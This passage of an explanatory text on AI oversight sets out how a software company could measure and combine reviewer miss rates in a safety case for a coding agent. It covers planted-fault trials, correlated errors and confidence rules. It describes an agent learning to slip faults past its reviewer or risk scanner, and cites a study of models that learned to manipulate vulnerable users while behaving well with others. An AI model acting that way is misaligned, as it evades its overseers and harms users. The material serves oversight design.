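Current models can also persuade real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. In the final study, the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations. These experiments measured persuasion, not whether people accepted false claims, and none of them involved code. The AI's advantage seemed to come from producing large amounts of information quickly, and coached experts could match it once the researchers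 held it to human speed and message length. The company could therefore limit the length of the agent's explanations, or have the reviewer read the code first, and then test whether either change reduces misses.

### Averages and chosen cases

An average error rate predicts future errors only if future cases resemble the test cases. In the company's trial, all the misses were interference faults, one of six equally common kinds. If wₖ is the share of faults of kind k, and mₖ is the reviewer's miss rate on that kind, then:

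average miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₆m₆ = (1/6 × 16%) + 0 + … + 0 ≈ 2.7%.

The company chose the share of each kind of fault when it planned the trial, but in use the agent's behaviour determines those shares. If training removed every other kind of fault and left 100 interference faults a year, about 16 would go live, rather than the three or so expected from the average error rate. The 16% is also an average, so if all 8 misses involved one pattern, an agent that produced only that pattern might get every fault through.

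Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the rest. If a tester tried such a model on 30 random users, there would be about a 55% chance that none of them would be vulnerable.

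Repeated resubmission can also get a fault past the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer has a 5% chance of missing a certain fault, and the agent resubmits the change after each rejection without fixing the fault. If each verdict is independent, the fault has a 40% chance of getting through within ten attempts. The company can prevent this by sending a rejected change to a programmer after the second attempt.

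If the agent's mix of faults could change, the safety case needs an upper bound on the reviewer's miss rate for each kind of fault, and its conclusion should rest on the highest of these bounds. The safety case should also state whether anyone trains the agent on the reviewer's verdicts. If so, the company can ask skilled programmers to study the reviewer's past misses and plant faults designed to get through. The miss rate on these faults will be higher than the average, and more relevant to an agent trained this way. But it may not hold for an agent more capable than those programmers.

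### Testing again after each change

A new version of the agent can immediately make the old measurement obsolete. Wen and colleagues gave both versions of their model the same problems and compared false approvals only where both had failed, so that a change in difficulty would not look like a change in persuasiveness. The company could run a similar check by giving the old and new agents tasks with known answers, finding the tasks where both produced faulty changes, and planting those changes in the reviewer's work. Faults from the new agent are a better test than the ones specialists wrote a year ago.

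A full trial takes 100 working days, and a supplier might release another version in that time. A trial of 60 faults would take only 20 days, but the reviewer would have to catch all of them to support the 5% premise. A reviewer whose true miss rate was 2.7% would do that only about one time in five. The same reviewer would fail even the full trial about two times in five, because it allows at most 8 misses and the reviewer would make about 8 on average.

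The company therefore needs a better reviewer or a premise that allows a higher miss rate. Planting errors continuously lets the company track the miss rate each week, so it may notice a large jump early. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the person who checks individual outputs from people who watch for trends across many outputs, and tracking the weekly miss rate belongs to the second group. While the company waits for a new version's results, it can keep using the old version, provided the supplier still offers it.

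## Adding a second judge or another check

The software company could add a second reviewer and release a change only if both approve it. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.25% of serious faults (0.05 × 0.05). With 100 faulty changes a year, one serious fault would go live about every four years, compared with five a year under a single reviewer.

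The second reviewer also adds false alarms, because either reviewer can block a change. If each wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,900 sound changes, again independently, the pair will reject about 965 of them instead of 495. The extra rejections may be worth accepting to cut misses by a factor of 20. But that reduction depends on the reviewers' errors being independent, and two people's errors can be related even if they never speak to each other.

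### Faults that are hard for everyone

The mathematics comes from attempts to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 independently written versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same test cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

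Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation a year earlier. They defined the difficulty of an input, θ(x), as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. In the review example, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer misses fault x. Two reviewers who work separately both miss fault x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the faults gives:

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

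The first term is the square of the average miss rate, which is the 0.25% above. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every fault is equally hard to spot.

In the company's trial, the reviewer missed only interference faults. Suppose two reviewers share this weakness, and each misses 30% of interference faults, which make up a sixth of all faults. Each still misses 5% of faults overall. Both miss the same 9% of interference faults (0.3 × 0.3), or 1.5% of all faults. The formula gives the same answer, 0.25% plus a variance of 1.25%. So three serious faults would go live every two years, six times as many as if the reviewers' misses were independent. Any fault the first reviewer misses must be an interference fault, so the second reviewer has a 30% chance of missing it too.

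The gap between the actual rate of joint failure and the rate expected under independence widens when hard cases are rarer. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and two such programs fail together 0.37% of the time. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only about 0.003% of the time. Adding the second program therefore prevents only about a third of the first program's failures.

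A second check can still be well worth having. Knight and Leveson calculated that groups of three versions deciding by majority would be, on average, ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups would be less reliable than some single versions. The formula likewise describes the average over randomly chosen pairs, which may not match the company's particular pair. To learn about that pair, the company would have to plant faults, have both reviewers judge them separately, and count the faults that both miss. By the rule of three, supporting a joint miss rate of at most 0.25% would take about 1,200 planted faults, each caught by at least one reviewer.

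### A partner with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee treated both programs as draws from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two to come from different methods, so that what is hard for one may be easy for the other. The variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

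A covariance can be negative, so two different judges can together miss fewer faults than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose the company pairs its reviewer with a specialist who misses only 3% of interference faults but 5.4% of the other kinds, which is also 5% overall. Then 0.9% of interference faults (0.3 × 0.03) get past both, or 0.15% of all faults. It would still be 0.15% if the specialist missed 10% of the other kinds, because the first reviewer catches all of those. A partner with a higher overall miss rate can therefore be more useful than a second copy of the first reviewer.

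This calculation is optimistic, because the trial showed only that the reviewer misses no more than about 6% of each of the other kinds. Littlewood and colleagues also see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between two checks.

If the company has detailed results for only one of the checks, it can still calculate a cautious limit on how often both miss the same fault. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* derives such a limit for a safety system with a software channel and a hardware channel, using the software's overall failure rate and the way difficulty varies for the hardware. Suppose a code scanner misses 40% of interference faults and 10% of every other kind, and the company knows only that its reviewer misses 5% of faults overall. At worst, all the faults the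 reviewer misses are interference faults. If the two checks fail independently within each kind of fault, both miss at most 2% of faults (0.05 × 0.4).

### THERP's levels of dependence

The nuclear industry's THERP method deals with related errors by a simpler rule. An analyst assigns one of five levels of dependence to a pair of tasks, based on how closely they are related in function, place and time. If the second reviewer misses a share k of faults when working alone, the level determines how likely that reviewer is to miss a fault that the first has already missed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out the formulas. With k = 5% for both reviewers, they give:

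| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | Result for k = 5% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 5% | 0.25% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 9.75% | 0.49% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 18.6% | 0.93% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 52.5% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% |

With 100 faulty changes a year, the last column is also the number of serious faults that go live each year. The two reviewers who share a weakness have a 30% chance of a second miss, which puts them between moderate and high.

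Each formula is a weighted average of k and certain failure, with a weight on certain failure of 5% at low dependence, 14% at moderate and 50% at high. So at low dependence, even a second reviewer who would miss nothing working alone would miss one in 20 of the faults the first reviewer missed. If the first reviewer misses 5% of faults and the safety case requires a joint miss rate of one in 1,000, the second reviewer must catch 98% of what the first missed, which is possible only at zero dependence.

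However, these weights had no documented basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate them from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated nuclear plant. In the eight pairs of actions they show, the weight ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two cases, among 12 to 16 students, in which a student failed both actions.

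The estimates are probably also too high. Yang and Park assumed that a student had a 0.1% chance of failing the second action when it did not depend on the first, although students failed the first action in these pairs between 6% and 33% of the time. With such a low baseline, nearly every joint failure looks like dependence. For example, if a third of the students who failed one action also failed the next, their method gives a weight of about 33%. If a quarter of students would have failed the second action anyway, the weight would be only 11%. The company can use THERP's levels to see how much dependence there could be before its argument fails, but it should not choose a level and treat the result as a measurement.

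### Less effort when somebody else will check

So far we have assumed that each reviewer still has a 5% miss rate after gaining a partner. But people often put in less effort when they share responsibility for a result, which psychologists call social loafing. The first reviewer may skim a change because a colleague will read it next, and the colleague may skim it because the first reviewer has already approved it.

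If both reviewers' miss rates rose from 5% to 15%, they would jointly miss 2.25% of faults under independence, about 4.1% at THERP's moderate dependence level, and 8.6% at its high level. At the high level, the pair would do worse than one reviewer who misses 5%. The pair loses its advantage over that single reviewer once each member misses just over 9% of faults at high dependence, or about 22% under independence.

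The company should therefore measure both reviewers' miss rates while they work as a pair, since each may miss more than they would alone. It can also hide each reviewer's verdict from the other until both are in, and record each person's misses separately. Gaube and colleagues say that organisations that divide oversight among several people need to assign tasks and responsibilities explicitly. One reviewer might be responsible for security and the other for interference between processes, but both would then need to know who covers everything else.

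A second reviewer also doubles the reading. If each reviewer reads 30 changes a day, the company needs the equivalent of about 1.3 full-time reviewers to read every change once and about 2.7 to read every change twice. For the same money, one person could spend twice as long on each change. The company would have to try both arrangements to find out which catches more faults.

The EU's AI Act contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Requiring both people to confirm a match makes sense because accepting a false match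 is the dangerous error.

Separate verification should stop one person from copying the other, but it does not make their errors independent. A system that searches millions of faces for the closest match tends to produce false matches that look a lot like the person it is searching for. These are hard for anyone to judge, so if one person confirms a false match, the other is more likely to confirm it too. The rule sets no limit on how often the pair may be wrong.

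### A person with an automated aid

A program might be a better second judge than another person, because it should make different mistakes. Strigini and others tested this idea in breast screening, where computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the person reading it. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals each read the same 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, with and without CAD. The original study had found no significant average effect of CAD.

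Povyakalo and colleagues defined the difficulty of each cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They scored each reader's performance without CAD as the share of cancers the reader flagged minus the share of healthy cases the reader flagged. Then they estimated how CAD changed a given reader's chance of catching a given cancer.

| Readers | Cancers | Change in the share caught with CAD | 95% confidence interval |
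|---|---|---|---|
| 44 weaker readers | 45 easier cancers, most of them marked by CAD | up 1.6 percentage points | 0.3 to 2.8 |
| 6 strongest readers | 15 harder cancers | down 14.5 percentage points | 3.4 to 25.7 |

The second result rests on only six readers, and the researchers, who call the analysis exploratory, chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. But other evidence is consistent with it. In two supplementary studies with many cancers that CAD had failed to mark correctly, radiologists caught significantly fewer cancers with CAD than without it. Patient Care, a trade publication, reports a separate study in which doctors' detection of marked cancers hardly changed with CAD (82.7% to 83.1%), while their detection of unmarked ones fell from 37.4% to 30.1%.

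This is probably because readers treat the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing is wrong, which is a form of automation bias. The CAD program's errors were also positively correlated with the readers' own, so it tended not to mark the cancers they most needed help with.

An aid can therefore make a reviewer miss more faults. A separate check cannot, as long as either check can block a change and the people involved stay as careful as before. Suppose a scanner marks 80 of the company's 100 serious faults a year. Without the scanner, the reviewer misses two of those 80 and three of the other 20. If the reviewer with the scanner catches all 80 marked faults but misses six of the others because they are unmarked, the total missed rises from five a year to six. To find out whether this is happening, the company should plant faults that the scanner does not mark. It could also have the reviewer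 reach a verdict before seeing the scanner's output.

### The Swedish screening trial

Much better evidence now exists for combining radiologists with modern AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and decided whether one or two of them would read each mammogram. High-risk mammograms went to two radiologists and the rest to one, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

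The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the closest equivalent to serious faults found in live software.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
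| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% drop in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The upper end was just under the 20% increase the researchers had set in advance as the limit for "no worse". The rise in the share of cancers caught was significant (p = 0.031). According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, an earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI support also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

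This is strong evidence that the arrangement as a whole works, partly because it comes from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. But the trial tested the AI's marks and its sorting together, so it cannot show which of them helped. It also does not show that the AI and the radiologists make independent errors. The arrangement links their errors, because when the AI wrongly gives a cancer a low risk score, no second radiologist checks the scan. The gains elsewhere evidently outweighed this.

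The software company could copy this arrangement by using a scanner to choose which changes get a second reviewer. Unlike tumours, which do not adapt to the screening software, an agent trained on the outcome of its reviews might learn what kind of change the scanner rates as low risk. More of its faults would then reach only one reviewer. The company could also send a random share of low-risk changes to a second reviewer and check how many faults turn up there.

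In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and a high enough AI score sent a mammogram to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. This design is closer to the independent second check that the company wants. One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09).

### Several lines of support for one claim

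The company can also add a second check to the safety case itself by giving two separate arguments for the same claim. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. British engineers used one for the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that diverse sub-arguments might make high confidence easier to reach in AI safety cases.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, work out how much a second leg adds. Each leg rests on evidence and on assumptions. Let a be the chance that the claim is false even though a leg's evidence supports it and its assumptions hold, and p the chance that its assumptions are false. For two legs, let r be the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. If the claim counts as false whenever no leg has true assumptions, then:

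doubt with one leg ≤ a(1 − p) + p

doubt with two legs ≤ a(1 − r) + r

With a and p both at 10%, one leg gives 81% confidence. A second leg raises this to 89.1% if the two sets of assumptions are independent, which makes r 1%, but only to 85.5% if r is 5%. If the two sets are always false together, r is 10% and the second leg adds nothing. These figures are deliberately cautious, because they treat two legs whose assumptions hold as no better than one. If two such legs made the claim certain, confidence would be 97.2% with independent assumptions.

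In the review example, the first leg might be the trial with planted faults, which assumes that those faults resemble the agent's own. The second might be a panel of specialists who re-examine approved changes, which assumes that the panel can see what the reviewer missed. If the same specialists plant the faults and sit on the panel, one gap in their knowledge makes both assumptions false, because they will neither plant a kind of fault they have never heard of nor recognise it in an approved change. A leg based on customers' reports of failures would not share that gap, but it would reveal faults only after they had gone live.

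Even members of a large, competitive community can make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements despite the independent checking in their field.

A second leg can even lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a safety case with two legs. One was a long series of tests without a failure, where an "oracle" judged whether each result was correct. The other was a mathematical check that the software matched its specification. In one example, either leg alone left a 12% doubt about the claim and the two together left 4.5%. In another, the second leg did damage:

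| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful mathematical check only | 96.6% |
| Tests without a failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

In this model, the software always passes the mathematical check if the specification is wrong. If the specification is right, the software is very unlikely to pass unless it is perfect, which the imaginary expert thought less than 1% likely. A pass therefore raised the expert's probability that the specification was wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%. It also made the test results less trustworthy, because the expert believed that a wrong specification usually went with a faulty oracle, which would have reported no failures however bad the software was.

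Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the expert's beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would behave this way. But something similar could happen at the software company. Suppose the specialists who planted the faults re-examine every change the reviewer approved in a year and find nothing wrong. If the reviewer's true miss rate is 2.7%, those changes should contain about three serious faults, and the chance that they contain none is only about 7%. The reviewer may have been lucky that year, or the specialists may overlook the same kinds of faults as the reviewer, in which case they probably left those kinds out of the trial too.

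## Putting a figure on confidence in the argument

After its second trial, the software company claims in its safety case that the reviewer misses at most 5% of serious faults. A manager deciding whether to rely on the case also needs to know how likely this claim is to be false. The two numbers are easy to confuse. The 5% is the reviewer's claimed error rate, while the probability that the claim is false depends on the evidence, including how large the trial was and how closely the planted faults resemble the agent's own.

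In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts a sunny day, and past records show that such predictions are wrong one time in 20. The resulting 95% confidence describes how reliable the forecasting is, which is separate from the content of the forecast.

An author can often gain confidence by claiming less. If the reviewer's true miss rate were 3%, 8 or fewer misses in 300 would occur about 45% of the time, so the trial barely supports the claim that the reviewer misses at most 3%. The trial gives stronger support for a limit of 5% or 6%, because 8 or fewer misses would occur only about 3% of the time at a true rate of 5%, and about 0.6% of the time at 6%.

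### The product and the sum of doubts

A safety case contains many claims, and somebody has to combine the doubts about them. Assurance 2.0 originally offered two rules for this. Suppose a claim follows when n supporting statements, including the warrant, are all true. Write c₁ for confidence in statement 1 and d₁ = 1 − c₁ for doubt about it, and so on. If the statements are independent, the chance that all of them are true is the product of their separate chances:

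confidence in the claim ≥ c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

The other rule starts from the ways the argument could fail. At least one statement would have to be false, and the chance of that is never more than the separate chances added together:

doubt about the claim ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but the sum of doubts does not need it. Both rules give limits instead of exact values because the claim might be true for a reason outside the argument.

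With invented figures, the company's argument might look like this:

| Statement | Confidence |
|---|---|
| No change goes live without the reviewer's approval. | 99% |
| The agent can cause serious harm only through a faulty change that goes live. | 95% |
| The reviewer misses at most 5% of serious faults. | 85% |
| The agent submits no more than 100 faulty changes a year. | 90% |
| Customers can absorb about five serious faults a year. | 90% |

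Multiplying the confidence levels in the table gives about 65%. Adding up the doubts instead gives 41%, which leaves 59%. The company can therefore be only about 60% confident that the agent is safe enough, even though each statement looks likely on its own.

Barrett and colleagues found the same thing when they applied both rules to a small piece of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that if an AI system enabled a new type of attack, its developer would detect the attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three sub-claims supported it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and the system goes offline within another day. Each sub-claim had one confidence figure for its evidence and another for its warrant, and a seventh figure covered the warrant for the step that combined them. With illustrative inputs,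 the product rule gave a confidence of 0.2, while the sum-of-doubts rule gave 0 because the doubts added up to more than 1.

Barrett and colleagues then asked how much confidence, p, each of the seven parts would need for 95% confidence in the claim. Adding the doubts gives 7p − 6 = 0.95 and multiplying the confidences gives p⁷ = 0.95, so p is about 99.3% either way. They doubt that anyone could reach this level for judgements about future events, and the fragment was only a small part of a full case. An argument with 100 equally doubtful parts would need about 99.95% confidence in each to reach the same 95%.

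The inputs are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues suggest having several language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting and revising expert estimates. They value this mainly because other people can repeat it. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so a reproducible figure could still be wrong.

Both rules also seem to give more thorough arguments lower confidence figures. If the company notices an unstated assumption, writes it down and supports it with 95% confidence, the calculated confidence in its top claim falls. The assumption was just as doubtful before anyone wrote it down, so the earlier figure was too high. Comparing the totals of two safety cases is therefore misleading unless they are equally explicit about their assumptions. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result by hand to reward careful reasoning,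 but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

### Choosing a rule to fit the argument

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both rules give very low figures and almost ignore how the argument works. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose a calculation based on why a claim has several sub-claims. Their example has three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

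| How the sub-claims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and they may be related in any way | 1 minus the sum of doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product of confidences | 61% |
| All are needed, and each depends on those before it | Product of 90%, 89% and 95%, the last two assuming that the earlier sub-claims are true | 76% |
| Each covers an equal and separate share of the circumstances | Average | 85% |
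| One covers everything that the others cover | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | 1 minus the product of doubts | 99.7% |

The results range from 55% to 99.7%, so the choice of row can matter more than the inputs. For the cyberattack fragment, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying the probabilities was the right choice after all. Each stage assumes that the previous one succeeded. Multiplying 48%, 81% and 56% gives about 22%.

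The rows that give higher confidence need careful interpretation. Suppose an argument divides the circumstances among three hazards that account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average, 90.5%, is a sensible figure for the next dangerous incident, which will fall under one of the three. Confidence that the developer has controlled all three hazards is only 68%, if the three judgements are independent.

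The last row applies to multi-legged arguments and depends on the legs being independent. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with 95% confidence from testing and 90% from automated analysis of the code. Together these give 99.5%, but if the assessor is only 90% sure that the two methods are different enough, the figure drops to just under 90%, below the 95% from testing alone. The formula assigns zero confidence if the methods turn out to be related, although the tests would still justify some.

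### What doubt does to an error rate

The company also needs to know what its doubt about the 5% claim implies for the next faulty change. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derive a limit that needs very little information. Suppose an expert doubts the claim "the failure rate is at most y" with probability x and will not say anything more detailed. The worst possibility consistent with this is that the rate is exactly y if the claim is true and 100% if it is false. The chance of failure on the next case is then at most:

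(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

In the review example, a failure is a miss, and y is 0.05. The trial leaves 5% statistical doubt. Suppose the company also thinks there is a 10% chance that the trial's results don't carry over to ordinary work, perhaps because the agent's faults are subtler than the planted ones. Adding the two doubts gives an x of at most 0.15. The limit on the chance of a miss is then 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.0075, or about 19%, compared with the 2.7% that the company measured.

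The 19% is easier to understand as a count of faults. If the agent submits 100 faulty changes, there is an 85% chance that about five go live and a 15% chance that all 100 do, for an average of about 19. Most of that average comes from the 15% chance that the claim is false.

More testing would therefore help less than the company might expect, because even if it planted thousands of faults and removed all the statistical doubt, the 10% doubt about whether the result carries over would keep the limit above 10%. The company can lower the limit with the existing trial by making a slightly weaker claim, that the reviewer misses at most 6% of faults. The trial leaves only about 0.6% statistical doubt about that claim, so x falls to 10.6% and the limit to about 16%.

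The limit is very pessimistic, since nobody expects the reviewer to miss every fault. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a more general calculation, called "chain of confidence" reasoning, which multiplies the risk if the argument is right by the chance that it is right, does the same for the case where it is wrong, and adds the two. If the company could show that its reviewer would never miss more than 20% of faults, the result would be 0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 20%, or about 7%. The reviewer missed 20% in the original trial, but a new version of the agent might raise that rate, so the company would need separate evidence for the ceiling. That evidence might be easier to get than further proof of the 5% figure.

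This limit is hard to meet for more dangerous systems. To show in this way that the chance of failure is below one in 1,000, an author must put the chance that the claim is wrong below one in 1,000, however low the error rate it states. Few arguments that rest on human judgement could justify that much confidence.

Doubt also raises the expected failure rate under less extreme assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled an engineer whose best guess is that a safety function fails 0.3% of the times it is needed. The true rate could be far higher but cannot be below zero, so uncertainty raises the expected rate above the best guess. When the engineer is only about 67% confident that the rate is below 1%, the expected rate is 1%, more than three times the best guess.

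They also asked 12 safety experts to judge a real design after a short presentation, and again after receiving more information and discussing it together. Three doubters gave it a very high failure rate. The other experts were about 90% confident that the rate was below 1%, yet their average estimate was 1%. Assessors sometimes allow for this informally. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, they settled for a claim ten times weaker because of doubts about how engineers had developed the protection software.

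### Reading a test result as a degree of belief

The 19% calculation treats the trial's 5% as a degree of belief, but a confidence level describes the testing method, not this particular reviewer. A person can get a probability that the bound holds only by combining the confidence level with what they believed before the trial.

After seeing 8 misses in 300, someone who had considered every miss rate from 0% to 100% equally likely should have about a 3% doubt that the reviewer meets the 5% limit. Using 5% for that doubt is therefore slightly cautious. A sceptic who had been 90% sure that the reviewer's true rate was 6%, and had given a 10% chance to 2.7%, should still have about an 18% doubt after the same trial.

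The company can reasonably treat the confidence level as a degree of belief if nobody had strong grounds for pessimism beforehand. The reviewer's earlier miss rate of 20% is a reason for some pessimism, although the retraining and lower workload weaken that reason. The safety case should state its starting assumption so that a reader with a different one can redo the calculation.

### Other methods and what they need

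Many researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence. The three families below differ mainly in how much an expert has to supply.

| Method | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | A diagram of which uncertain things depend on which, with a probability for each in every relevant combination of circumstances | A probability for each thing in the diagram, which changes as evidence arrives |
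| Dempster-Shafer methods | The weight of evidence for a claim, against it, and left uncommitted | A belief in the claim and an upper limit, called its plausibility |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | A few partial beliefs, such as "90% sure that the rate is below 5%", with any test results | The worst result consistent with those beliefs |

Bloomfield and Rushby present an example Bayesian network in which an "oracle" judges whether software has passed its tests, much as the reviewer judges the agent's changes. They assume a 95% chance that the oracle is correct if the specification is correct, and a 2% chance if the specification is incorrect. In their model, correct software passes about 99% of the time, but faulty software passes 33% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the software is correct only from 98.5% to 99.5%. If the software fails, there is still a 59% chance that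 it is correct, because the oracle may be wrong. Requiring the specification to be easy to test, which makes a good oracle more likely, lowers the chance that faulty software passes to 13%.

The model shows how much depends on the quality of the judge, which simply multiplying probabilities would hide. However, Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the probabilities were "plucked from the air". Their earlier Assurance 2.0 paper says experts can rarely give credible figures for all the combinations a network needs. They now recommend networks only for steps whose sub-claims depend on one another in complicated ways.

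Dempster-Shafer methods let an expert express ignorance. An expert might assign 70% to "the reviewer misses at most 5%", 10% to "the reviewer misses more", and leave 20% uncommitted. The belief in the first claim is then 70% and its plausibility is 90%. These two figures are more informative than a single figure of 80%, which could equally describe an expert with excellent evidence that the chance is 80%.

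Problems arise when an assessor combines several opinions, because Dempster's original rule assumes that the sources are independent. If two experts both give the figures above, the rule raises belief in the claim to about 90%, even if one of them has only read the other's notes. Researchers have since proposed many alternative rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the question is unsettled. They also consider these methods a poor fit for the logical steps of an argument.

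Conservative Bayesian inference requires the least input from an expert, and the x + y − xy limit is a simple example of the same idea. In software assurance, engineers may start from a "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no faults, and use it to estimate how long the program will run without a critical failure. Nobody believes a human judge is perfect, so the company would have to start from a belief about the size of the error rate instead.

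### Counterexamples to the published methods

Working at NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested 12 proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related approach, and one used weighted averages. Most proposers had supported their method with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced those examples where they could, then built variants, often with extreme inputs, to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 methods.

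One method calculated confidence that a system was safe because its engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. Graydon and Holloway varied the confidence that the list was complete:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.4% |

In the bottom row, the engineers have almost certainly overlooked a hazard, yet the result hardly changes. Similarly, the calculation in the review example would stay near 90% no matter how likely it was that the reviewer could not recognise some kinds of fault.

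Other methods can hide a weak claim among strong ones. If confidence is high in 19 of 20 sub-claims and very low in the other, the average will still be high. Averages also depend on how the author divides the argument. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the author splits the stronger one into ten parts at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Counts of resolved defeaters have the same weakness.

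Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0 people check the logic before anyone calculates a probability. An assessor would never accept a sub-claim with 0.01% confidence, so no one would do the calculation. Their formula also multiplies by confidence in the warrant. In the hazard example, it gives 89.9% when the list is 99.9% certain and 76.5% when it is 85% certain, which is much more sensible. They also say that if a test campaign were divided, confidence in each part would be lower than in the whole, so the average should not rise much.

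This answers the extreme cases better than the moderate ones. Suppose 19 sub-claims have 99% confidence and one has 70%, and an assessor decides that 70% is just good enough to count as true. Averaging gives the main claim about 98% confidence. If the main claim needs all 20 sub-claims, and they are independent, its confidence should be about 58%. The logical check does not prevent this error, so the author still has to choose the right rule for combining the figures.

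Graydon and Holloway also want controlled experiments or historical studies, because a worked example cannot show that a method gives trustworthy answers in general. They say that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. Nobody seems to have met this standard. Bloomfield and Rushby defend their new method with derivations and examples, which may well be correct but are not the kind of evidence Graydon and Holloway want. A historical study would be difficult because unsafe systems are rare and each safety case is different.

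### What practitioners think

Few practitioners trust these calculations. Barrett and colleagues report a study in which Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no opinion or an unclear one, and one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce the varied evidence in a safety case to single numbers, and others doubted that the results would be trustworthy. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

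The interviews are better evidence of whether assessors accept these methods than of whether the methods are accurate. No more than two of the 19 interviewees named any one of Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory as a way they gained confidence, so many of the critics had probably never used the methods seriously. But even a correct figure will have little influence on experienced assessors' decisions if they do not believe it.

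### Judgement and numbers

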